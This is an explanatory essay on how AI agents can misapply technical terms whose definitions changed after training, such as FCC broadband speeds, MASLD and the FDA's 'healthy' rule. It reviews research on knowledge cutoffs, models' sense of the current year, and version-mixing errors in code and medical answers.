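# When a technical term has changed since an AI model was trained

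## How technical definitions change after a model is trained

A large language model learns what technical terms mean from how people use them in its training data, which includes books, web pages, reports, laws and manuals. That data ends at some date, but standards bodies, legislatures, medical societies and software developers keep revising their definitions afterward, often without changing the word itself. Someone instructing the model may therefore use a term in a sense that rarely appears in its training data.

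In a conversation, misreading a term may produce one odd sentence, which the reader can question. The error matters more when the model works as an *agent*, carrying out a task over several steps with tools such as a search engine, a spreadsheet or a database. The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. An agent that misreads a term at the first step may drop the wrong rows from a table, do every later step correctly, and give its principal a single wrong number.

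### Counting the homes with broadband

The US definition of broadband is a small, well-documented example. By law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications in the United States, must report every year on whether fast internet service is reaching all Americans, so it sets a minimum speed for a connection to count. In 2010 the FCC raised this benchmark to 4 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 1 Mbps for uploads, usually written 4/1. In 2015 it raised the benchmark to 25/3. The FCC's *2024 Section 706 Report* (2024), adopted on 14 March of that year, raised it to 100/20. The FCC (2026) was still measuring coverage at 100/20 when it announced its newest report on 14 August 2026.

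Here are four invented addresses on one road, with the fastest fixed service that anyone sells at each.

| Address | Speed on offer (Mbps) | Broadband at 4/1 (2010)? | At 25/3 (2015)? | At 100/20 (2024)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mill Lane | 15/1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 Mill Lane | 50/10 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 Mill Lane | 300/10 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 Mill Lane | 500/500 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | | **4** | **3** | **1** |

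The number of homes with broadband is three under the 2015 benchmark and one under the 2024 benchmark, although their connections haven't changed. The house at number 3 has three times the download speed of the FCC's current benchmark and fails only on upload speed. An agent that remembered only "broadband is now 100 megabits" would count that house and report two, which is not the correct total under any of the three benchmarks.

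Suppose a county office gives this instruction to an agent in October 2026. The agent runs on a model whose *knowledge cutoff* is the end of 2023, meaning that its training data contains little or nothing from after that date. In American policy documents up to then, broadband meant 25/3. This is the model's *learned sense* of the word, the meaning it uses when nothing in the prompt defines the term. The agent returns three. Its speeds and arithmetic are right, but the learned sense has become a *stale sense*, one that was once correct but that the FCC has since replaced for this use.

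The phrase "for the use at hand" matters because the correct definition depends on the task. The *definition in force* is the one that the responsible body or community applies on a given date, and in October 2026 that is 100/20. But the county may want its count for a table that runs from 2016 to 2022, in which every other figure uses 25/3. The *as-of date* of the task, meaning the date of the facts or documents it concerns, is then 2022. The *applicable version*, meaning the version of the definition that settles this particular task, is the older one, and the right answer is three homes. An agent that changed the answer to one would commit an *anachronistic error*, which is an answer that is correct for another version of the standard but wrong for the one the task requires. Reporting three homes in a table for 2026 would also be an anachronistic error, because that table requires the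 newer version.

Current rules can also still use old numbers. BEAD, a federal grant programme that provides 42.45 billion dollars for new networks, sorts locations by speed. The FCC notes that BEAD classes a location as "unserved" if it cannot get 25/3 and "underserved" if it cannot get 100/20. For a BEAD application, number 1 Mill Lane belongs in one group and numbers 2 and 3 in the other. An agent that had learned to treat 25/3 as obsolete could not tell the two groups apart.

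The obvious remedy is *retrieval*: finding documents and placing them in the model's prompt before it answers. Ideally, these include the *source definition*, the wording in the document or body that sets the definition, which tends to contain details that a summary leaves out. Strictly speaking, the FCC's benchmark defines "advanced telecommunications capability", a term in the statute, though the FCC has sometimes written "broadband" for simplicity. It now distinguishes the two because broadband also includes services that fall short of the statutory definition. The Census Bureau asks households whether they have "broadband (high speed) Internet service such as cable, fiber optic, or DSL" and does not ask about speed. If all four households on Mill Lane subscribe to such a service, the Census Bureau would count all four as having broadband.

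### Kinds of change

The threshold for broadband changed while the word stayed the same. An outdated threshold can affect more of a model's work than an ordinary outdated fact, and it is harder to notice. A model with a 2023 cutoff will also name the wrong FCC chair, since Jessica Rosenworcel chaired it in March 2024 and Brendan Carr does now. That error is confined to one sentence, where anyone can check the name and correct it. An old threshold affects every count, map and grant decision that the agent makes with it, even if the threshold doesn't appear in any of them. A careful principal who looks up the four addresses will find that the speeds are right and may still miss the outdated threshold.

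The FCC relied on the older 25/3 definition in seven successive reports, and anyone who reads their coverage figures still needs it, so it isn't false in the way that an old name is. The benchmark is also designed to change. Congress left words such as "advanced" and "high-speed" for the FCC to define, and the FCC does so by looking at the speeds that providers sell, that common applications need, and that customers choose when they can. The benchmark rises as those speeds do, but not on a schedule. The FCC considered an increase in its 2016 and 2021 reports and decided against it both times.

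In medicine, the name and the criteria for a liver disease changed together. For decades doctors used the term non-alcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD) when a patient had fat in the liver and no other liver condition, such as viral hepatitis or alcoholic liver disease, to explain it. In late 2021 three associations of liver specialists (American, European and Latin American) began a formal review. *From Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease to Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease* reports that 236 panellists answered four rounds of online surveys and held two meetings, and that a proposal needed 67 per cent of the votes to pass. Seventy-four per cent agreed that the disease needed a new name, and stigma was one of the matters they weighed. The panel's statement, published in June 2023, replaced NAFLD with metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease, or MASLD ("steatotic"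 refers to the fat in the organ).

The diagnostic criteria changed as well. Doctors diagnosed NAFLD by ruling out other causes of fatty liver. According to *Circulating angiopoietin-like protein 8 (ANGPTL8) and steatotic liver disease*, a patient with MASLD must have fat in more than 5 per cent of the liver and at least one of five risk factors: excess weight, raised blood sugar or type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, raised triglycerides, or low HDL cholesterol. *Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatotic Liver Disease and Obesity* gives the cut-offs for these factors, including a body mass index of 25 (23 in Asian populations) and a blood pressure of 130/85. So a patient with a fatty liver, no other liver disease and none of the five risk factors had NAFLD under the old criteria but does not have MASLD.

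A model may well have learned that MASLD is the new name for NAFLD without learning that the definition also changed. If an agent with that knowledge were told to update a patient register to current terminology, it would change the label on every record, including those of lean patients who met the old definition but don't meet the new one.

The harm this does depends on the task and is often slight. The panel wanted inclusive criteria so that decades of NAFLD research would still describe the same population, and *From NAFLD to MASLD* reports that in later comparisons the new definition captured nearly everyone the old one did. *Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease* adds that the current European guidelines use the two names as synonyms when they draw on older evidence. Swapping the labels therefore makes little difference to a rough estimate of how common the disease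 is. It is not safe when deciding whether a particular patient may enter a MASLD trial, because that patient may be one of the few who meet the old definition but not the new one.

A two-column list of old and new names also can't fully capture the change, because the categories themselves changed. The old scheme divided fatty liver disease into non-alcoholic and alcohol-related. *MetALD in Clinical Practice* explains that the 2023 scheme replaced this split with an umbrella term, "steatotic liver disease", and added a category, MetALD, for patients with both metabolic risk and heavier drinking. Some older papers also use MAFLD, from a separate proposal with similar criteria. An unfamiliar abbreviation can at least prompt a search, but a familiar word such as "broadband", whose definition has changed since 2015, may not.

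The hardest change to notice is in the rule that uses a term, when the word and its definition stay the same. This happened in the FCC's annual report. The statute requires the FCC to determine whether service of this standard "is being deployed to all Americans", and whether the pace is reasonable and timely. In its reports from 2018 to 2021, the FCC treated this as a question about progress. In 2024 it emphasized "all Americans" and asked whether everyone had access. It concluded that they did not, because about 7 per cent of the population, and about 28 per cent of people in rural areas, could not get 100/20 over a fixed connection on the ground.

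In 2025 the FCC changed its approach again. In a fact sheet for that year's inquiry, it proposed going back to incremental progress and asked for comments on whether to keep 100/20. It kept the figure, and its August 2026 report finds that deployment is reasonable and timely. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026) gives the numbers behind the finding: 96.9 per cent of people had access at 100/20 in June 2025, up from 94.5 per cent two years before, and some 10.6 million people still had none. The improvement may have contributed to the finding. But the 2024 standard included not leaving large groups of Americans without access, and it is hard to see how leaving out 10.6 million people would have met it.

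The 2026 report also leaves out affordability and adoption, which the 2024 report had considered, and drops the long-term goal of 1,000/500 Mbps that the FCC had set alongside the new benchmark. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, Gomez (2026) did not dispute the 100/20 benchmark but objected to both decisions, arguing that a network is of little use to people who cannot afford it or cannot get a reliable signal.

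A state government might ask its agent to apply the FCC's test to the state's own coverage data. The agent looks up the benchmark, finds 100/20, and confirms that the figure has not changed since 2024. It then applies the 2024 test and reports a failure, though the 2026 test might well give a pass. If anything, checking the definition makes things worse, because it gives the agent a reason to stop looking. Checking an ordinary outdated fact is enough to correct it, but here the agent also has to check whether the test has changed.

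Real changes often combine these patterns. They occur when the German parliament amends a statute, when a developer changes what a function in a software library accepts, and when professional jargon shifts in meaning, sometimes with nobody to announce the change.

### The dates of a change

One date is seldom enough to describe when a definition changed. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the word "healthy" on food labels when it appears with information about a food's nutrients. The agency adopted its latest criteria for the word by issuing a rule on 19 December 2024 and publishing it eight days later in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Manufacturers may use the new criteria from the rule's *effective date*, which lawyers elsewhere call entry into force, and must use them from its *compliance date*.

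FDA's *Food Labeling* (2024), the text of the rule in the Federal Register, gives an effective date of 25 February 2025 and a compliance date of 25 February 2028. On 24 February 2025, the FDA (2024) added a notice to its announcement of the rule and postponed the effective date to 28 April, because the president had asked agencies in a memorandum to review rules that had not yet taken effect. The compliance date did not change. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Healthy Rule Report* confirms that the rule took effect on 28 April 2025.

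The source definition in the Federal Register opens with February 2025 as the date the new criteria took effect. That date is no longer right, but the correction is in a separate notice, so an agent that retrieves the rule and reads the top of the page will get the outdated date. A model with a January 2025 knowledge cutoff will have learned the same date, which was correct at the time.

Under the original 1994 rule, a "healthy" food had to stay below limits for total fat, saturated fat, cholesterol and sodium, and supply at least 10 per cent of the recommended daily amount of one nutrient, such as calcium, iron or fibre. The new rule drops the limits on total fat and cholesterol and adds one on added sugar. It also replaces the nutrient minimum with a minimum amount of food from a recommended group, such as half a cup of vegetables or its equivalent. Salmon failed the 1994 test because of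 its fat but now qualifies. A highly sweetened breakfast cereal with added vitamins could pass in 1994 but fails the new test. *FDA Final Rule Updates the “Healthy” Nutrient Content Claim* (Bondoc, Vetesi and colleagues, 2025) also lists fortified white bread and sugary fruit snacks among the foods that no longer qualify, and nuts, seeds and plain water among those that now do.

| Date of the label | Criteria a manufacturer may use | Salmon | Sweetened cereal that meets the 1994 criteria |
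|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 April 2025 | 1994 only | not "healthy" | "healthy" |
| 28 April 2025 to 24 February 2028 | 1994 or 2024 | "healthy" | "healthy" |
| From 25 February 2028 | 2024 only | "healthy" | not "healthy" |

For nearly two years and ten months, two definitions are in force at once, and a manufacturer may choose between them. According to Bondoc and colleagues, Congress provided in 2024 that both sets of criteria override state requirements until the compliance date, so it is hard for a shopper to sue under state consumer law over a cereal that fails the new standard.

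October 2026 falls inside this period. Suppose a food company asks its agent that month which of its products may be labelled "healthy". An agent that knows only the old definition will reject the salmon, and an agent that applies only the new one will reject the cereal. Both are wrong for labels used now, but if the company is planning labels for the summer of 2028, the agent that rejected the cereal is right. The as-of date has to come from the task, and the question "may this product say healthy?" does not include one. Under either definition, an agent would also be wrong to sort a catalogue into healthy and unhealthy products, because the FDA states that a food which does not qualify is not for that reason "unhealthy".

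A definition can also stay the same when the document it is based on changes. The new "healthy" rule takes its food groups from the 2020–2025 edition of the Dietary Guidelines for Americans. In January 2026 the US government published a new edition, which replaces the old limit on added sugar, 10 per cent of daily calories, with 10 grams per meal. Gibson Dunn's *HHS and USDA Publish Updated Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026) points out that this does not amend the rule. An agent that applied the new sugar limit to the label criteria would be using a definition that no one has adopted.

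Other changes have fewer dates, or different ones. The FCC's benchmark has an adoption date but no compliance deadline, because it is a yardstick for the Commission's own reports and no internet provider has to comply with it. The date of the data also matters, since the report that the FCC adopted in August 2026 describes coverage as of June 2025. MASLD has a publication date, but no authority set a date by which doctors had to stop writing NAFLD. The new name spread as one guideline after another adopted it, and hospital records from before June 2023 will still contain the old one.

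## Why a model is unsure where its knowledge ends and what year it is

The county's agent had good reason to look up the broadband benchmark before using it. Its training data ended in December 2023 and it received the instruction in October 2026, so a regulator could have changed the threshold in between. But an agent can notice that gap only if it has both dates roughly right. If it assumes the current year is 2023, it will see no reason to check.

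A model has no dependable source for its training cutoff or the current date. The documents it learns from don't mark where the collection ends, and they can't show when somebody will use the model, which may be years later.

### Old pages in new training data

Developers usually state one cutoff for the whole model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) calls this the *reported cutoff* and contrasts it with the *effective cutoff*, which is defined separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia or a newspaper. A resource's effective cutoff is the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. In the paper's example, someone asks for tax advice from a model whose developer advertises a cutoff of 2023, but whose knowledge of the tax code matches 2022.

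To measure effective cutoffs, "Dated Data" collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's *perplexity* on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, one word fragment at a time. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. Text that resembles the training data gets a lower perplexity, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

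One of the models was RedPajamas, whose training data includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. Its developers had published the data, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for the cause. They found that over 80 per cent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that all the models in the study drew on. New releases of Common Crawl contain plenty of old text, and those from 2023 include versions of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016. Other websites host some of these copies. The developers of another model, FalconRW, left out every page from Wikipedia's own site, but its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was still around January 2020.

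Developers try to remove repeated text before training, but their filters miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so several old versions of a page can remain alongside the single new one. Removing duplicates can also make the problem worse. The Pile, an open dataset, includes the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, has a sharp minimum in exactly that month. When Pythia's developers trained a second version without the duplicates, the effective cutoff moved earlier, because older copies from the web now made up more of the Wikipedia text. Larger and smaller versions of Pythia had the same effective cutoff.

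Cheng and colleagues measured whole resources and did not compare subjects or individual terms, but the same process should make the effective cutoff vary by subject, because some subjects have far more old pages than others. A crawler collecting pages about American broadband in mid-2024 would have found nine years of pages that use 25/3 and only a few months of pages that use 100/20.

Nobody outside the company can check this for most commercial models. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the research institute behind the open OLMo models, Marone says the group ran the same analysis on some closed models but could not verify the results.

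### Three cutoffs for one model

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated models' training cutoffs without access to their training data, by asking them about the news. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, generated about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles. The researchers reviewed these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025, that they judged nobody could have answered before the event. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the reported facts, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. The researchers then compared these dates with the developer's stated cutoff and the cutoff the model gave when asked.

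| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

The average mark of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff. The FCC adopted the 100/20 benchmark between those dates, in March 2024, so a reader would expect the model to have learned it if they went by OpenAI's date, but not if they went by the measured one. The model declined only 32 per cent of questions about later events and attempted the rest, mostly without success.

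gpt-oss-120b gives its own cutoff as September 2021, which is about two years too early. This is safer than a date that is too late, since an agent that places its cutoff in 2021 will look up more than it needs to. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model to be cautious about what it knows, or that the model is poor at assessing itself. A simpler explanation may be that gpt-oss-120b picked up the date from web pages about GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model for which OpenAI stated the same cutoff.

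Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The second drop is close to Anthropic's stated cutoff. The model had a good deal of knowledge about the middle period, which includes the FCC's change, but declined 47 per cent of the questions. Pęzik and colleagues think Anthropic may have trained it on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of newer material. They could be right, but their results for at least ten other models, from eight other developers, also show a drop in the second half of February 2023. A shared cause, in the questions or in the web data all these companies use, seems at least as likely.

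The measured dates are estimates too. A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if the training data covers them, and the drop then appears before the data ends. For technical terms, however, the measured dates are probably too late, because the average story in the benchmark appeared in about ten news outlets, and few amendments to a technical standard get that much coverage.

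In one of its informal tests, the group asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers called for action. The model answered from older, higher American limits and did not mention that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. Meta's stated cutoff for the model is December 2023, so its training data could hardly have included the new limit. If the model had been given both its cutoff date and the current date, it could still have warned that occupational limits might have changed.

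### What developers publish

For their 2025 comparison, Pęzik and colleagues found a single stated cutoff for each model from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and none for the models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Amazon. For one model from AI21, two sources gave dates about five months apart.

Anthropic now distinguishes two dates. *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for a model it released on 1 September 2026, lists a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which the page defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both dates are June 2026 for this model. For its predecessor, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists both as January 2026.

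Anthropic gives Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. The FDA's rule on "healthy" foods took effect between those dates, on 28 April 2025. A food company that consulted Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* would find only the July date and might assume that the model had learned about the rule's postponement. That would be a poor assumption, because the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's technical report on the model, gives February 2025 as the end of its public web data.

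The two kinds of date may also explain why an earlier version of the Anthropic help page gave March 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, while *LLMLagBench* lists January. Two separate dates are more informative than one, but readers have to know where to find them. Anthropic's *Models overview* shows a single date, June 2026, for all four of the company's current models and refers readers to another site for both dates.

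### Two estimates of the current year

Developers can supply today's date in the *system prompt*, the instructions placed ahead of the user's message, as Meta does with Llama 3. (A task's as-of date may be different, and an agent has to get that from the request.) But a model that can repeat the date may not use it in everything else it writes. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University tested this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026), using two ways to measure which year a model treats as current.

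Their *associative year* comes from verb tense. They gave a model the opening words "In [year] there" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. After "In 1960 there", the likely words are "was" and "were". After a year that has yet to come, they should be "is", "are" or "will". The associative year is the first year *y* for which

p(past tense | *y*) < p(present or future tense | *y*).

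Across 13 *base models*, the associative year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. Base models have been through the main stage of training but not the later stage in which developers teach them to follow instructions.

Llama 3.1 8B, with training data up to December 2023, has an associative year of 2022, but by Cheng and colleagues' method its knowledge of Wikipedia best matches May 2019. So a model can place the present close to its cutoff even though much of what it has learned is years older.

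Questions about recurring events had a similar result. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two base models, OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, for the most recent instance of 18 things, such as the last city to host the Summer Olympics. Only 4 per cent of the answers were right for 2023, when the training data ends, and 81 per cent named a real but earlier instance. A question about the latest version of a standard might well get an outdated answer too, though the group did not test one.

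The *declarative year* is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. The group took the average answer to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" As a base model, OLMo2-1B gave scattered answers, averaging 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After *fine-tuning*, the later stage of training on example questions and answers, it gave 2023 every time.

The fine-tuning examples determine much of that answer, and the most common year in them is 2023. When the group removed every example that contained a year and repeated the fine-tuning, the model answered 2021. When they added a fixed number to all the years in the examples, the answer shifted by the same number. So the model would still answer 2023 in October 2026 if its prompt didn't include a date.

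### Attempts to change the year

van Adrichem and colleagues next tried to move both years to a chosen target, using versions of OLMo2-1B. The simplest method was a system prompt that stated the current year, which they tried with every target from 1900 to 2250, 351 in all. In a version of the model that had seen such prompts during fine-tuning, the declarative year matched the target 94.6 per cent of the time and the associative year 1.7 per cent of the time. In a version without that preparation, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 per cent.

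The 1.7 per cent figure may understate how well a prompt would work for a model from 2023 used in 2026, because most of the targets were decades or centuries away from the training data. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, so at most 12 of the 351 targets could have matched, and about six did. With 2029 as the target, both years were correct.

The second method, fine-tuning on the examples with altered years, produced eight models, each with a different target year. The declarative year came within a year of the target in all eight, but the associative year matched the target in only one. For some targets near 2023, the associative year came close. Otherwise it mostly fell back to around 2020.

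The group also tried *weight editing*, in which researchers directly change some of the numbers a model has learned. One edit successfully changed the stated year, and a separate edit successfully changed the links between years and verb tenses. The tense edit brought the associative year to within six years of all eight target years and matched five exactly, but the model still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year. The table shows the results for three of the target years, and each cell gives the declarative year followed by the associative year.

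| Method | Target 2008 | Target 2029 | Target 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 2008 / 2020 | 2029 / 2029 | 2058 / 2030 |
| Fine-tuning on altered years | 2008 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2058 / 2050 |
| Editing the stated year | 2008 / 2022 | 2029 / 2022 | 2058 / 2022 |
| Editing the verb tenses | 2023 / 2005 | 2023 / 2029 | 2023 / 2060 |

The two years seem to depend on different parts of the network. In OLMo2-7B the group found a single pattern of internal activity, at the last digit of the year in the prompt, that controls the verb tense. When they replaced it with the pattern from a prompt about another year, the tense changed to suit that year. They found nothing comparable for the declarative year. When they switched off a few layers at a time, the layers that affected the answer varied with the wording of the question.

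The group repeated only the prompting test on nine other models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with up to 27 billion parameters. The best, Qwen 3.5 27B, matched every target when asked, and its verb tenses matched 53 per cent of them. Accuracy did not rise steadily with size, and all nine are small compared with the leading commercial models.

The study also did not test the meanings of words, so it is an inference that a model with the right date may still interpret technical terms as they were used in its training data. The inference is plausible because a model learns what "broadband" means much as it learns verb tense, from a vast number of sentences in the main stage of training, and one line about the date does not change what it learned there.

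The main reason for doubt is that the tense test measures only the model's next word, so the model has no chance to reason first. An agent that works through a task in writing could start from the date, note that the FCC may have changed its benchmark since 2023, and run a search, even if 25/3 is still the first figure it produces. It would be easy to test this directly by stating the date in the prompt, asking how many homes on Mill Lane have broadband, and checking which benchmark the model applies.

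## How old and new definitions mix in a trained model

Suppose the county switches to a model whose training data runs to June 2026. That data includes the FCC's 2024 report and about two years of articles that use 100/20, so the model had a chance to learn the current definition. It may still answer with 25/3, because the data also includes nine years of text in which 25/3 was correct.

During training, the model receives a passage and predicts the next word fragment. The training program then adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the fragment that actually came next more likely. It adjusts the same weights for an article from 2016 as for one from 2025, without sorting the text by date or version.

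Suppose the words "broadband means a download speed of at least" occur 100 times in the training data, followed by "25 Mbps" 80 times and "100 Mbps" 20 times. A model that matched this data perfectly would give 25 a probability of 80 per cent. It could predict the figure more accurately where the surrounding text hints at a date, for instance by mentioning the 2024 report. The county's instruction contains no such hint, so the older figure would still be more likely, more than two years after the FCC replaced it. Real models also learn from paraphrases and related text, so this count can't predict their answers exactly.

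Researchers have studied this mixing most closely in software, where every release has a number and anyone can check what was correct in it.

### Three Python libraries and 29 versions

A software library is a collection of ready-made functions that programmers call by name in their own code, using settings called *parameters*. The function names and parameters form the library's application programming interface, or API. A new version may add functions, remove them or change their parameters, but a project can stay on an older version for years. The older version then applies, as it did for the county's table from 2016 to 2022.

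In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep such versions apart. They wrote about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three Python libraries for machine learning and scientific computing. For each version, they compared the official documentation with the functions in the installed software. They called a function *stable* if its parameters were identical in every version, and *evolving* if it was added or removed or its parameters changed. Between 33 and 71 per cent of functions were evolving, depending on the library.

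The questions came in three forms. In code completion, the model filled in a missing function call in real code from a project that used a known version. In identification, it named a function from a description. In signature recall, given a function's name and a version number, it listed all the parameters from memory. The models had no tools and no *thinking budget*, so they could not write out any reasoning before they answered.

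The table gives average scores out of 100 for the best model from each of the four developers, plus GPT-5.5, which came second overall.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
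| Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

Cipollone and colleagues put the gap at 7 to 10 points for even the strongest models, but by these averages it is slightly smaller for the top three. The gap was 12.6 points for GPT-4.1, the oldest OpenAI model among the thirteen models they tested, so it has narrowed in newer models. Size alone did not have the same effect. The largest of three Qwen3.5 models scored higher than the smallest, but their scores on evolving functions fell at almost the same rate from older versions to newer ones.

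That fall is the main evidence of mixing. Scores on stable functions hardly changed from version to version, while scores on evolving functions were lowest for the newest versions. This is not only because the newest versions came out after the training data ended. The gap also widened for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose stated cutoffs are later than every version in the benchmark. For models with a cutoff in the middle of the range, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it.

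Cipollone and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code programmers had written for each version by the time of training. This is plausible, since programmers have had longer to write code for an older version, but the researchers don't report a count of that code to compare with the scores. They also rely on the developers' stated cutoffs, and the measurements of gpt-oss-120b showed that a model's knowledge can drop off months before the stated date.

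### Errors that belong to another version

The researchers had a record of every version, so they could sort wrong answers automatically. In an invented example, the function `resize` has a parameter called `method` in version 1 and `mode` in version 2. A model that gives `method` when asked about version 2 makes an anachronistic error. If it gives `style`, which no version had, the answer counts as *unknown*. An answer counts as *invalid* if it uses the wrong function but that function exists in the required version.

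When models had to choose a function, anachronistic errors made up about 1 per cent of answers or less for nearly all of them. Cipollone and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the models have learned the differences between versions, because a model that fails tends to default to a common function that exists in most versions. Its choice is then wrong but not out of date.

Anachronistic errors were much more common when models had to list parameters, at roughly 4 to 14 per cent. On PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 87.1 per cent of the parameters GPT-5.5 gave were right, 6.3 per cent belonged to another version and 6.5 per cent were unknown. About half of its mistakes would therefore have been correct at another time. In code completion, its rate of anachronistic errors was only 1.5 per cent, probably because it could leave out optional parameters it was less likely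 to get right.

The benchmark combines all this in a single score for ranking models. If *S* is a model's score on stable functions and *E* its score on evolving ones, then

score = 2*SE* / (*S* + *E*) − ½ × (standard deviation of *E* across versions) − ½ × (rate of anachronistic errors).

The first term is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either *S* or *E* is low, so a model can't make up for poor results on evolving functions by doing well on stable ones. The researchers calculate the score for each library and task, then average the scores. For GPT-5.4, the first term is about 89, and the two penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 points reduce it to 86.0, the highest score of any model.

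### What naming the version does

When the researchers added a description of the missing function to the code completion prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library version as well brought no measurable gain.

The description came from the library's documentation, but the researchers had removed the function's name, its parameters and any mention of a version, so it did not explain how the function worked in a particular version. The gain therefore shows that models do better when they know what the missing function is for, not that documentation corrects version errors.

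The result for version numbers is also limited, because a version number can only correct mistakes that depend on the version, and stable functions outnumbered evolving ones by about five to one in this task. On evolving PyTorch functions alone, adding the version number changed three models' scores by between −0.1 and 1.6 points. Every signature-recall prompt stated the version, so its effect on that task is unknown, but anachronistic errors were common even with it.

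Cipollone and colleagues then repeated the PyTorch test on three models with a thinking budget. The table shows how many points lower each model scored on evolving functions than on stable ones.

| Model | Oldest version | Newest version | Newest version, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 24.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 | 20.2 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 10.9 |

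Reasoning narrowed the gap a little, and the gain from naming the version rose to between 1.7 and 2.8 points. The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 code completion tasks. Every prompt stated the version, and the model never used the tool. They did not test a full coding agent, which could also read the installed library's files or run the code and see an error message.

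### Rust functions that change without a new name

The programming language Rust has a new release about every six weeks. In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) turned 588 changes in Rust and its libraries into programming tasks and gave them to ten models. The models solved 56.1 per cent of tasks about changes made before their training cutoff and 32.5 per cent of tasks about later ones. They failed 44 per cent of the tasks about changes their training data could have included, although some of these failures were probably ordinary programming mistakes.

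Models solved 65.8 per cent of tasks that needed a function newly approved for general use, but only 38.0 per cent of those that involved a *behavioural change*, in which a function keeps its name and parameters but does something different. A behavioural change is the closest parallel in software to the change in the meaning of "broadband".

Liang and colleagues suggest that models favour older patterns because these are more frequent in the training data, partly since programmers keep using familiar methods. As an example, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a task suited to a function that Rust had approved in March 2024. The model wrote an older, less safe solution that still worked, and switched to the new function once the prompt described it. But the model's training cutoff was April 2024, only a month after the function's release, so it may have seen hardly any examples. The frequency explanation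 is reasonable, but this is a single case and not a measurement.

### Medical answers that have changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested eight models for outdated medical knowledge using Cochrane reviews, which pool the available studies on a medical question and are updated as evidence comes in. For example, a 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections concluded that better studies were needed, but the 2019 update found that the drugs may reduce the risk of further infections. The researchers collected 16,501 questions of this kind, including 512 on which the conclusion had changed, and asked the models whether the evidence supported the treatment, refuted it or was insufficient.

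On the 512 changed questions, six of the eight models matched the old conclusions better than the latest ones. The margins were small, 0.2 to 4.8 points on *F1*, a measure of accuracy that here weights the three possible answers equally. The other two models, Llama 3.3 70B and OLMo 2, matched the latest conclusions better, by 7.4 and 2.9 points.

Vladika and colleagues overstate their results when they report that all eight models consistently rely on outdated knowledge. The models gave the outdated answer 32 to 41 per cent of the time, and random guessing among the three possible answers would do so 33 per cent of the time. "Not enough information" was also the right answer to 46 per cent of the questions under the old conclusions but only 31 per cent under the latest ones, so a model that often gave that answer out of caution would look outdated even if it had never learned any of the old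 reviews.

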